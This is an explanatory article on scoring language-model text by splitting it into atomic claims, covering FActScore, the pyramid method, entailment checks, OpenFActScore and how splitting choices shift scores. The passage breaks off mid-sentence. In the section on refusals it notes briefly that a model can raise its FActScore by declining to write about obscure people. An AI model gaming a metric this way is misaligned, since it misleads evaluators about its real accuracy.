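# Scoring generated text by splitting it into atomic claims: FActScore, its descendants and their limits

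## Why split a text into atomic claims at all?

Claim-level evaluation means splitting a text into short statements that each carry a single piece of information, then checking them one by one. These statements are called atomic claims, though many papers call them atomic facts or subclaims. Researchers apply the method mainly to the output of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these systems produce long, fluent answers that mix correct and incorrect statements. The best-known score of this kind, FActScore, is the percentage of a text's atomic claims that a trusted source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced it in *FActScore* (2023). The practice of counting small units of content goes back to work on news summaries in the early 2000s.

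A single verdict on a long answer loses information, and so does a verdict on each sentence. When Min and colleagues had annotators check short biographies from the ChatGPT of that time, the average sentence held 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Some earlier evaluators passed a text only if the source supported everything in it. Under that rule, the two biographies in the paper's opening example both score zero, although the source supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10.0% in the other. Other evaluators added a middle label, "partially supported", which Min and colleagues consider subjective and a likely cause of disagreement between annotators. Counting the supported claims gives a number in place of that label.

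### The procedure in outline

Most of these methods follow the steps set out by Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*: split the text, judge each piece against outside sources, and combine the judgments. When the source is large, finding the relevant passages is a separate step. Such a method might be given this two-sentence biography, whose first sentence is an example from the paper: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic. He was born in 1791 and designed the Analytical Engine."

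A language model usually does the splitting, or decomposition, given a short instruction and some worked examples. Here it should yield six claims: Babbage was French, was a mathematician, was a philosopher, was a food critic, was born in 1791, and designed the Analytical Engine. The evaluator also chooses a knowledge source, the text that will count as the authority, such as Wikipedia, a set of search results or one supplied document. A search tool then retrieves passages relevant to each claim, and a verifier, either a person or a model, decides whether the passages support it. A decent encyclopaedia article on Babbage would support four of the six claims, since he was English and not a food critic. The share of supported claims, 67% in this case, is the text's factual precision. The same biography would get one out of two if judged sentence by sentence, and would fail if judged as a whole.

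Wanner and colleagues list partial credit as one benefit of splitting. Splitting also shows where the errors are and makes evidence easier to find, because a search for Babbage's nationality is simpler than a search for everything in the sentence at once. These benefits depend on the claims being atomic, but Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) point out in *Dissecting Atomic Facts* that the field has no agreed definition of an atomic fact. Wanner and colleagues borrow one from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism (a property of one individual, or a relation between individuals), but most of the literature does not define the term, partly because the earlier method that the unit comes from did not need a definition.

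### The pyramid method

That method came out of automatic summarisation. Evaluators scored a machine's summary by comparing it with one written by a person, but this was unreliable because people summarising the same articles pick different content and put the same content in different words. At the Document Understanding Conference, an annual contest for summarisation systems run by the US standards agency NIST, assessors compared each entry with a single human summary. One analysis found that the choice of human summary affected the scores more than the choice of system did.

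Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the pyramid method in 2004 as a remedy, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) gives the full account. Annotators compare several human summaries of the same material and group stretches of text that convey the same information. Each group becomes one summary content unit, no longer than a clause, with a label in the annotator's own words. Its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In their example, six people summarised the story of José Ignacio López, a General Motors executive who moved to Volkswagen. All six conveyed that López left GM for VW, so that unit has a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, March 1993, which became a separate unit with a weight of 3. The units form a pyramid when sorted by weight, with a few at the top that everybody mentioned and many at the base that only one writer included.

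This scheme splits texts into units by comparing what different writers included. The date of López's move is a separate unit because some writers gave it and others left it out, so nobody has to decide in the abstract whether "left GM for VW in March 1993" is one fact or two. A method that splits a single generated text has no such comparison to guide it.

To score a new summary, annotators add up the weights of its units and divide by the largest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4, four of weight 3, and others of lower weight. The best possible four-unit summary contains both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 14. Six combinations of units reach that total, so the method allows for several equally good answers. A summary with units of weight 4, 3 and 1, plus one unit that is not in the pyramid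 and counts as zero, scores 8/14, or 0.57.

This original score behaves like a precision measure. A modified version behaves like recall because it divides by the best total for a summary of average human size, whatever the size of the summary under test. In the 2005 contest, the modified version correlated better with two assessors' overall ratings (0.81 and 0.90, against 0.77 and 0.86). Annotators also no longer had to split up the content of a machine summary that matched nothing in the pyramid, which many of them had found confusing. FActScore has to split up the content of every sentence. It also drops the pyramid's weights, so a birth year counts as much as the thing that made the person famous.

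### Entailment takes over from the human checker

People need to write the content units from a human summary only once, but they must check for those units again in the summaries from every new system. Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, used a model to do the checking. They observed that this check was already a standard task in language processing, called textual entailment. By the usual definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* credits to Dagan and colleagues, text T entails statement H if a person reading T would typically infer that H is most likely true. This standard relies on ordinary human understanding and is much weaker than logical proof. The relation is contradiction if T rules H out and neutral if T leaves H open. Entailment is also directional, so "López left GM for VW in March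 1993" entails "López left GM", but not the reverse.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) still used human checkers but asked them a narrower question. They wrote short "atomic content units" from each reference summary, and crowd workers marked each unit as present or absent in a machine summary. The basic score is the fraction of units marked present. People agree fairly well once the units are fixed. Agreement between workers was about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections.

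In a footnote, Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of atomic facts may be impossible. They argue that this does little harm to comparisons, since every system is scored against the same list of units. This is a good defence when the units come from a reference, but it doesn't apply to FActScore, which splits each generated text into its own list of units and uses the length of that list as the denominator.

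### Splitting claims to check them

Research on fact verification also moved to units smaller than a sentence. Entailment research had mostly asked whether one text supports the whole of a sentence, whereas *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022) tested each proposition within a sentence. Raters marked more than 45,000 propositions in news and Wikipedia articles, each as a subset of the words in a sentence, and judged whether a second article on the same topic entailed each one. For example, a sentence about the Andy Warhol Museum in his hometown of Pittsburgh and its art collection contains at least three propositions. A short biography of Warhol supports the one about his hometown but neither confirms nor contradicts the other two. About 90% of the sentences with any informative content held more than one proposition. Of the sentences with some support in the other article,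 74% were only partly supported, and a standard entailment label would have grouped these with sentences that had no support at all. The texts were ordinary news and encyclopaedia prose, so the mix of supported and unsupported content that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's sentences is not specific to chatbots.

In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced the use of a language model to do the splitting, which later methods rely on. They took Wikipedia sentences, along with the web pages cited for them, and prompted GPT-3.5 to split each sentence into individual facts, which gave an average of 3.0 subclaims per sentence. The results made automatic splitting look practical. Crowd workers found that the subclaims covered everything in the original for 92.3% of sentences, and that 97.7% of the subclaims correctly conveyed part of it.

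The cited pages fully supported 33.0% of the sentences in the development set, partly supported 54.7% and did not support 12.3%. They fully supported 55.8% of the subclaims and partly supported 18.2%, so splitting made partial support less common but did not eliminate it. These figures are weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues had removed sentences that didn't split and sentences that looked trivially supported, and kept only 16.3% of their material.

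The automatic verifiers in these projects were mostly entailment models, fairly small networks trained on pairs of texts with human labels. Min and colleagues instead prompted a general-purpose language model with the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". Using a language model as a judge requires no special training data and has become common. However, unlike a fixed entailment model, the judge can change its verdict when the instruction is worded differently.

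### Truth, faithfulness and coverage

Papers in this field often use "faithfulness" for several different things. One can ask whether a text is true, whether it agrees with a particular source that somebody supplied, or whether it conveys what a reference text contains. Faithfulness in the strict sense is agreement with the supplied source. (Some researchers, as the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes, also use the word for whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal reasoning. That is a separate subject.)

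*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which truth conflicts with faithfulness to a source. A user supplies a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The faithful answer is "Mars", which is false, and the true answer, "Paris", is unfaithful. More realistic cases are common in summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a news article on the London mayoral race that never mentions the year. One system's summary correctly added "2016", as the human summary had. Correct additions like this were the exception in 2020. Over 90% of the material that systems added from outside the article was wrong, so a check for faithfulness also caught most of the falsehoods.

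More recent evidence shows that the two checks can give very different results. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both over the claims in an answer. An answer is unfaithful if the reference fails to support any one of its claims. It is factually incorrect only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific, checkable claim is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore unfaithful but still factually correct. The team collected 900 answers to quiz-type questions with short reference answers, and a human annotator passed 499 of them as factually correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, acting as judge under a faithfulness-style prompt, marked 381 of those 499 as hallucinated. Under a prompt that asked about factual correctness, the number fell to 76. The count for Anthropic's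 Claude Opus 4.7 fell much less, from 84 to 54, so the two judges evidently interpreted the same loose instruction differently. The annotator had applied the factual standard, so many of GPT-5.4's 381 rejections would be right by the standard of faithfulness. Finer splitting doesn't help here, as Valjakka and colleagues remark, because it changes the pieces of text the judge checks but doesn't specify which standard to apply.

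Claim-based scores for truth measure agreement with a source. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately and ask only whether the knowledge source supports a claim. Wanner and colleagues give the example of "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", which passes when checked against the right book. Support is a reasonable stand-in for truth when the source is broad and reliable, but when the source is a single document the user supplied, the same calculation measures faithfulness to that document.

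To measure coverage, or recall, the evaluator instead splits the reference text and checks whether the generated text entails each of its claims, much as the pyramid method did with human summaries. Suppose a reference on Babbage states that he was a mathematician, was born in London, and designed both the Difference Engine and the Analytical Engine. The two-sentence biography above conveys two of these four claims, so its coverage is 50%. Its errors about France and food do not affect that figure. Factual precision, in turn, does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues describe a ChatGPT-era biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but tells how she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen.

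## How does FActScore arrive at its number?

FActScore gives each response a score and then averages those scores over a set of prompts. Let y be a response, A(y) the list of atomic claims in it, and C the knowledge source. The score of the response is

f(y) = (number of claims in A(y) that C supports) / (number of claims in A(y))

and the score of a model M over prompts x is

FActScore(M) = E[ f(M(x)) | M responds to x ],

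which is the average of f over the prompts that the model answers. The Babbage biography above, with four supported claims out of six, has f = 0.67. Suppose the same model writes a second biography with 18 supported claims out of 20, and declines to write a third. Its FActScore is the mean of 0.67 and 0.90, or 0.78. Pooling the claims would give 22 out of 26, or 0.85, so under FActScore a short biography counts for as much as a long one. The refusal doesn't enter the calculation.

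Refusals need separate treatment because they contain no claims, which leaves f undefined. An evaluator could score them as 0, but then admitting ignorance would cost a model as much as inventing a whole life. Scoring them as 1 would make silence the best policy. Leaving them out avoids both problems but creates a milder one, since a model can raise its score by declining to write about the people it knows least. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. (Their formula has no penalty for short responses, though the software they released adds one.)

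### Three assumptions, and why biographies

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues tested biographies against English Wikipedia because that pairing roughly meets these conditions. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia's coverage of people is fairly good and fairly consistent. Biographies also made it easy to vary the subjects' nationality, profession and fame.

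This choice helps with disputes and with conflicts in the source, but not with the assumption of equal weight.

Even here some claims were open to dispute. When two annotators labelled the same claim differently, about 70% of the disagreements arose because the label was debatable, not because of carelessness. For example, one biography called Gerhard Fischer an inventor, as does the title of his Wikipedia article, but the metal detector he patented in 1931 had a forerunner made by Alexander Graham Bell in 1881. Wikipedia is also occasionally inconsistent. Its pages give both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. Min and colleagues consider such cases rare for biographies, and they advise against using the score on debatable subjects or with sources that often conflict.

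### The human study of 2023

The first FActScores came from human annotators. Min and colleagues tested three systems current in early 2023: InstructGPT (the OpenAI model text-davinci-003), ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. They used Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, to sample 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The sampling gave equal weight to five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They asked each system "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name.

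InstructGPT first split every biography into claims, and annotators corrected the splits. They split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so InstructGPT split too finely more often than too coarsely. A second group, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test, then compared each claim with Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. "Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. The work cost $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled the same claims, and they agreed 96% of the time on InstructGPT's text, 90% on ChatGPT's and 88% on PerplexityAI's. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

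The results, in percent, were as follows.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | **42.5** |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | **58.3** |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | **71.5** |

ChatGPT's score of 58.3 is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the share left after refusals are excluded. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they count as failures even when they are true. Some are irrelevant because they depend on an earlier mistake. A generated text about the singer Ylona Garcia listed her in a television programme where Wikipedia does not place her, so the claim that the programme is a TV show became irrelevant. Others are about the wrong person, as when a request for John Estes produced a sentence about the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's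 biographies contained whole sentences of this second kind, compared with roughly 1% for the other two systems, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the request. Excluding all irrelevant claims from the denominator would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5 to about 85 and ChatGPT's from 58.3 to about 65. The treatment of irrelevant claims can therefore change a score by as much as the difference between two systems.

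Fame mattered even more, with ChatGPT's score falling from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. The score of PerplexityAI, which uses search, halved. This was a surprise because earlier work on short questions had found that search kept accuracy from falling much on rare topics. The averages in the table therefore depend heavily on the mix of people. The sample gave obscure people as much weight as famous ones, and weighting people by how often they are looked up would presumably have produced higher scores.

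Precision also fell over the course of a text for all three systems. Min and colleagues think this is likely because biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which occur often in training data, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones. If so, tests of short answers will miss some of the errors that models make in long ones.

PerplexityAI uses a search engine and could in principle score 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, so Min and colleagues examined 30 of its "not supported" claims to find out why they failed. Ten contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence in a name, number or date. For example, PerplexityAI called the baseball player Eric Hacker his league's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia says Pitcher of the Week. Three contradicted a sentence less literally. Seven looked wrong only when the whole page was considered, usually because the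 page would have mentioned the fact if it were true, such as a role for the actress Julia Faye in *Cleopatra*. Five were subjective, often because the system had copied a journalist's praise. One was irrelevant, one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia, and three were annotators' mistakes. So about two thirds were factual errors by the system, and about a third of those errors were identified mostly by what Wikipedia left out. PerplexityAI's citations didn't help distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones, since 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had a citation.

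A claim's absence from Wikipedia is weaker evidence against it when the person is obscure, because obscure people have short pages. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about rare people and that Wikipedia didn't support, then searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was good enough, though 30 claims is a small sample.

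### The automatic version

Human annotation cost $4 per biography, too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues built an estimator that replaces the annotators with software.

FActScore first splits the response into sentences and sends each one to InstructGPT with the request "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts" and several worked examples. In practice, these examples define what counts as an atomic claim, but the claims in them are not always atomic. One example breaks down a sentence about the four teams that a footballer named McCoy played for during his professional career. It yields eight claims, two for each team, such as that he played for the Broncos and that he played for the Broncos during his professional career. If he had never played for the Broncos, that one mistake would count as two false claims.

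The estimator next retrieves evidence for each claim from an April 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, cut into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A retrieval model ranks the passages on the subject's page by relevance to the claim and returns the top five. Restricting the search to one page avoids confusion between people with similar names but misses facts that appear only elsewhere in Wikipedia. The choice of retrieval model made almost no difference to the results.

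The verifier then receives the five passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?". If the model's probabilities are available, the software compares the probability of "True" with that of "False". Otherwise it looks for one of the two words in the model's reply. Min and colleagues tried two verifiers, ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, a small open model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. They also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing answers, but this worked less well because the questions were often vague. For example, when asked for Samuel Oboh's job, the system answered "Vice President" instead of the expected "Architect", so it marked a true claim as unsupported.

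A language model's biases can also affect its verdict. Inst-LLaMA marked the claim that Oboh is Nigerian as supported, apparently because of his name, although a passage describes him as a Canadian architect. To counter this, Min and colleagues added a second check with a nonparametric language model, which predicts missing words by looking for matching phrases in a body of text. The check hides each token of the claim in turn, computes how likely that token is under the model given Wikipedia, and averages the results. The claim passes if the average exceeds 0.3. The combined version, or ensemble, counts a claim as supported only if it passes both the verifier and this second check. Neither has an "irrelevant" label, so the automatic score can count a true statement as supported even if it has nothing to do with the subject.

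The table gives the estimated scores, with the distance from the human score in brackets.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| Inst-LLaMA ensemble | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
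| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| ChatGPT ensemble | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |

Min and colleagues report an error rate of less than 2%, but that figure uses the best verifier for each system: the Inst-LLaMA ensemble for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a version without the second check for PerplexityAI. No single verifier stays within 2 points on all three. Someone evaluating a new model has no human score to show which verifier suits it, and the wrong choice can make the estimate wrong by 10 points or more. Min and colleagues recommend running both the Inst-LLaMA ensemble and ChatGPT with passages, and reporting how well the two agree. Both rank the three systems correctly.

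The 2% also refers to the total, not to single claims. Random verdicts come closer to the human totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT than Inst-LLaMA with passages does, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well each verifier picks out unsupported claims, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT with passages reached an F1 of 80.2 out of 100, while the Inst-LLaMA ensemble reached 70.5, even though the ensemble's total was within half a point of the human total. ChatGPT judged individual claims better, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, which raised its totals. In 70% of the 30 wrong ChatGPT verdicts that Min and colleagues examined, the retrieved passages held no direct evidence either way. F1 is the more relevant measure for deciding which sentences of a biography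 to distrust, and the F1 results are much less impressive than the 2%.

FActScore then used its estimator to score 6,500 biographies of 500 other people, written by twelve models and by humans. Human annotation would have cost $26,000. The human-written biographies scored higher than those from any model, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones of the same family. Scores from the two recommended verifiers had a correlation of 0.99 across the 13 sources. The only test outside biographies was a small trial on ChatGPT's summaries of ten language-processing papers, where the estimator gave a score of 73.6% and human annotators gave 66.2%.

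### OpenFActScore

The estimator depended on models that outsiders could not inspect or preserve. OpenAI controlled InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the original LLaMA weights became hard to obtain as newer versions replaced them. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the software so that any model from the public repository Hugging Face can do the splitting and the checking. They tested Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. In their experiments, they dropped the nonparametric check and relied on the verifier's written "True" or "False".

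To test the splitting, they compared each model's claims with the human-corrected claims from 2023 using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and has a maximum of 1. Gemma scored 0.867, OLMo 0.864 and Qwen 0.619, partly because Qwen's output repeatedly included explanations of its reasoning. The test is lenient because it scores each machine claim only against the closest human claim, so omitting or repeating claims lowers the score little.

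To test the checking step, they gave the models the human-corrected claims and compared the resulting scores with the human ones. Gemma's scores were off by 6.3 points on InstructGPT, 1.7 on ChatGPT and 4.2 on PerplexityAI, a total of 12.2. The totals for the two verifiers that Min and colleagues recommend are 11.7 and 12.7, so a free model did about as well as the originals. OLMo split text well but checked claims poorly. It accepted far too many and overestimated InstructGPT's score by 24.6 points.

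Lage and Ostermann settled on OLMo for splitting, since its training data are public as well as its weights, and Gemma for checking. They ran this pair on the biographies that ten of the 2023 models had written. Its scores correlated with both original estimators at above 0.99, but they were much lower:

| Model | ChatGPT with passages | Inst-LLaMA ensemble | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
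| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

GPT-4's score ranges from 50 to 73 across the three columns, even though the biographies were the same. A FActScore is therefore informative mainly when compared with other scores from the same splitter, verifier and copy of Wikipedia. The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these models differed so much in quality that almost any sensible method would rank them similarly. The original estimators rank the two closest models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, in different orders.

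Lage and Ostermann do not explain the drop. The splitting is an obvious possible cause, because Gemma came within 2 points of the human score for ChatGPT when it worked from human-corrected claims, but gave scores well below those of both original estimators when OLMo supplied the claims.

### Where current models stand

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the size of the improvement depends on what counts as an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still uses the FActScore prompts but grades the answers differently. OpenAI's o3 model lists the claims in a biography that are relevant to the request, then checks them in batches of ten with a web browser and marks each one true, false or unsure. Without web access, the error rate was 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3, according to the card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, the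 rates were 1.0% and 5.7% (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). An error rate of 3.7% is not equivalent to a FActScore of 96.3%, because this procedure drops irrelevant claims, accepts evidence from anywhere on the web and allows an "unsure" verdict.

Checking claims against Wikipedia alone gives a lower figure. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopaedia articles from memory, beginning with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in its own articles to new subjects. They extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and left 30.5% undecided. A companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), gives the size of the audit as 2,010 subjects and 20,092 claims. FActScore labels claims only as supported or not supported,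 so it would have reported about 68%. That is slightly below PerplexityAI's 2023 score, though the two aren't fairly comparable because the subjects differ. Wikipedia supported around 98% of the claims it could settle, but this can't be seen from FActScore's two labels because they group refuted claims with undecided ones.

The undecided claims may be true details that Wikipedia omits or inventions that nobody has refuted. About 43% of the articles were on subjects with no Wikipedia page. Saeed and Razniewski also checked these articles against 133 selected websites, which supported 57.6% of the claims for which they had usable evidence.

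Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, report the same dependence on the evidence source. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with five methods meant to make it more accurate, then tested the results on four sets of prompts, including 495 FActScore biography prompts. Changing either the evidence source or the language model used as judge moved the scores more than any of the training methods did. But the methods produced few significant gains over the original model, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the source or judge has a large effect.

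Error rates are high again on harder questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and required citations for factual claims. Outside programming, a claim failed if the cited source didn't exist or didn't contain what the model attributed to it. Claude Opus 4.5's average failure rate was 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without it. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, the rates were 38.2% and 53.8%. Both models date from late 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. The standard is stricter than FActScore's, since a true claim fails if its citation doesn't support it. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 with search cited a wrong or missing source for 7.0% of claims, but the content didn't match the source for 29.5%.

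## How finely should a text be split, and how much does the split change the score?

Take the sentence "She was born in Lyon in 1950 and studied physics", and suppose that only the year is wrong. Its factual precision depends on the split:

| Number of claims | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two | born in Lyon in 1950; studied physics | 1/2 |
| Three | born in Lyon; born in 1950; studied physics | 2/3 |
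| Five | was born; born in Lyon; born in 1950; studied; studied physics | 4/5 |

Finer splitting raises the score from 50% to 80%, even though the sentence and its mistake stay the same. If one of n claims is false, the score is 1 − 1/n, so splitting off more true claims raises it. Finer splitting can also lower the score. If both the city and the year are wrong, the same three splits give 1/2, 1/3 and 3/5.

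### What makes a split good

Wanner and colleagues look for three qualities in a decomposition: coherence (the text states each claim), completeness, which they call coverage (the claims together leave nothing out), and atomicity (each claim is as small as possible). Their example sentence describes Babbage as a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A list that includes "Babbage was a dancer" is incoherent, because the sentence doesn't say that. A list containing only "Babbage was a mathematician" is incomplete, so any errors in the rest of the sentence go unchecked. "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic" is not atomic, so if "food critic" is wrong, the text also loses credit for "philosopher".

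Coherence does not depend on whether a claim is true. If a sentence says Babbage was French, the splitter should produce that claim even though it is false. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warns about splitters that correct mistakes in the text. If the splitter replaces a wrong birth date with the right one, the verifier accepts the claim, and the text gets credit for a date it got wrong.

### The same biographies, split six ways

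Wanner and colleagues tested how much the choice of splitter matters by splitting the twelve models' biographies from the FActScore study with six methods. Four were prompts for a version of GPT-3.5: FActScore's own, the one from WiCE, one with the instruction to "split the sentence as much as possible", and a new one with examples based on Bertrand Russell's philosophy. A fifth prompt also supplied a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The sixth method used a grammar parser to extract the claims and GPT-3.5 only to turn the resulting fragments into sentences.

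They compared the methods with a measure called DecompScore. For a decomposition method D and texts y,

DecompScore(D) = E[ number of claims in D(y) that their original sentence supports ],

which is the average number of coherent claims per text. The verifier is one of FActScore's, but it receives the original sentence instead of passages from Wikipedia. An invented claim adds nothing to the count and subtracts nothing from it.

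| Method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-based examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| "As much as possible" | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Parser alone | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 |

The parser's low FActScore comes more from inaccurate claims than from fine splitting. Only 86% of its claims were supported by the sentence they came from, compared with 94% or more for the other methods. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". With the parser, GPT-4 also scored below ChatGPT and a version of the small open model Alpaca, although it scored highest with every other method.

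The five prompts give average FActScores within 2.3 points of each other. The finest and the coarsest both give 33.0, even though the finest produces more than twice as many claims. Splitting changes the score much less here than in the Lyon example, where every extra claim was true. In real biographies, finer splitting increases the number of false claims as well as true ones, and if both grow at the same rate, the score doesn't change.

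Some models' scores changed more than the averages did. Replacing FActScore's own examples with the Russell-based ones lowered GPT-4's score from 55.9 to 51.1 but raised that of StableLM, the weakest model, from 13.5 to 13.8. The twelve models ranked in the same order under both prompts. WiCE's prompt lowered the scores of the three Alpaca models by 3 to 6 points, more than those of any other model, probably because the Alpaca models write short biographies and FActScore's software penalises responses with few claims.

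Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim not supported by the sentence it came from before checking the rest. Doing this raised the average FActScore by 2.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the method. WiCE's prompt gained the most, although the filter removed only 0.2 claims per biography from its lists. Refusals probably explain much of this gain. The data included replies in which a model apologised for having no information, and the methods split these into claims too. A refusal that loses all its claims would then drop out of the average instead of lowering it with a very poor score.

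Scoring claims instead of whole sentences changes the score far more than changing the prompt does. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) scored biographies from five models against Wikipedia both ways, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to split and judge the text. For GPT-4o, Wikipedia supported 79.2% of the claims but only 53.2% of the sentences. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 64.7% and 34.7%. The gap was between 26 and 30 points for every model. Part of it may come from subjective statements, which the team removed from the claims but not from the sentences. Most of it is to be expected, because a sentence holds about five claims and fails if any one of them is false.

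### Worked examples and Russell's atomic facts

Instructing the model to split "as much as possible" had almost no effect. The prompt with that instruction used the same worked examples as FActScore's prompt, and the two produced nearly the same number of claims and, for the sentence about Nash, the same list. The Russell-based prompt had an equally plain instruction but different examples, and it produced a third more claims. Wanner and colleagues conclude that the examples influence the split more than the instruction does. The number of examples seems to matter little, since reducing the fixed examples in FActScore's prompt from seven to one added only 1.3 claims per biography. These results come from one GPT-3.5 model and a handful of instructions, so they may not hold for newer models, which could follow instructions more closely.

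For their own examples, they kept the 21 sentences that FActScore uses and rewrote the claims by hand. They combined Russell's properties and relations of individuals with neo-Davidsonian semantics, which builds on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson and counts events as individuals too. The first half of the Lyon sentence then becomes

∃e [ birth(e) ∧ of(e, her) ∧ in(e, Lyon) ∧ in(e, 1950) ],

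or in words, there was an event which was a birth, was hers, took place in Lyon and took place in 1950. Each detail of the event can become a separate claim, and none of the claims has to repeat the others.

FActScore splits the sentence about the footballer McCoy and his four teams into eight claims and counts one wrong team twice. The Russell-based split also has eight claims, but only one for each team, so one wrong team makes only one claim false. The other four claims are that McCoy had a professional career and that the Chargers, Vikings and Jaguars are from San Diego, Minnesota and Jacksonville. The last three are about American football in general, and a model would get credit for them even if it knew nothing about McCoy.

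The new prompt also produces far fewer claims than the theory calls for. Wanner and colleagues split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy by hand and found 15 claims, while their prompt produced eight. The prompt did not split the date, and it dropped the word "rich" from "rich legacy". None of the six methods produced the simplest claim, that Hitchcock died.

### Does a longer list mean a better split?

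Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest DecompScore, provided that a reading of its output also shows small claims and few omissions. This condition is necessary, because the number alone can't distinguish a fine split from a repetitive one. In the sentence about Nash, GPT-4 wrote that he had shown a natural aptitude for mathematics from a young age, and that he earned bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject in 1948 from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. The paper prints the claims that each method extracted. From those lists one can work out the score that the sentence would get if a single detail were wrong:

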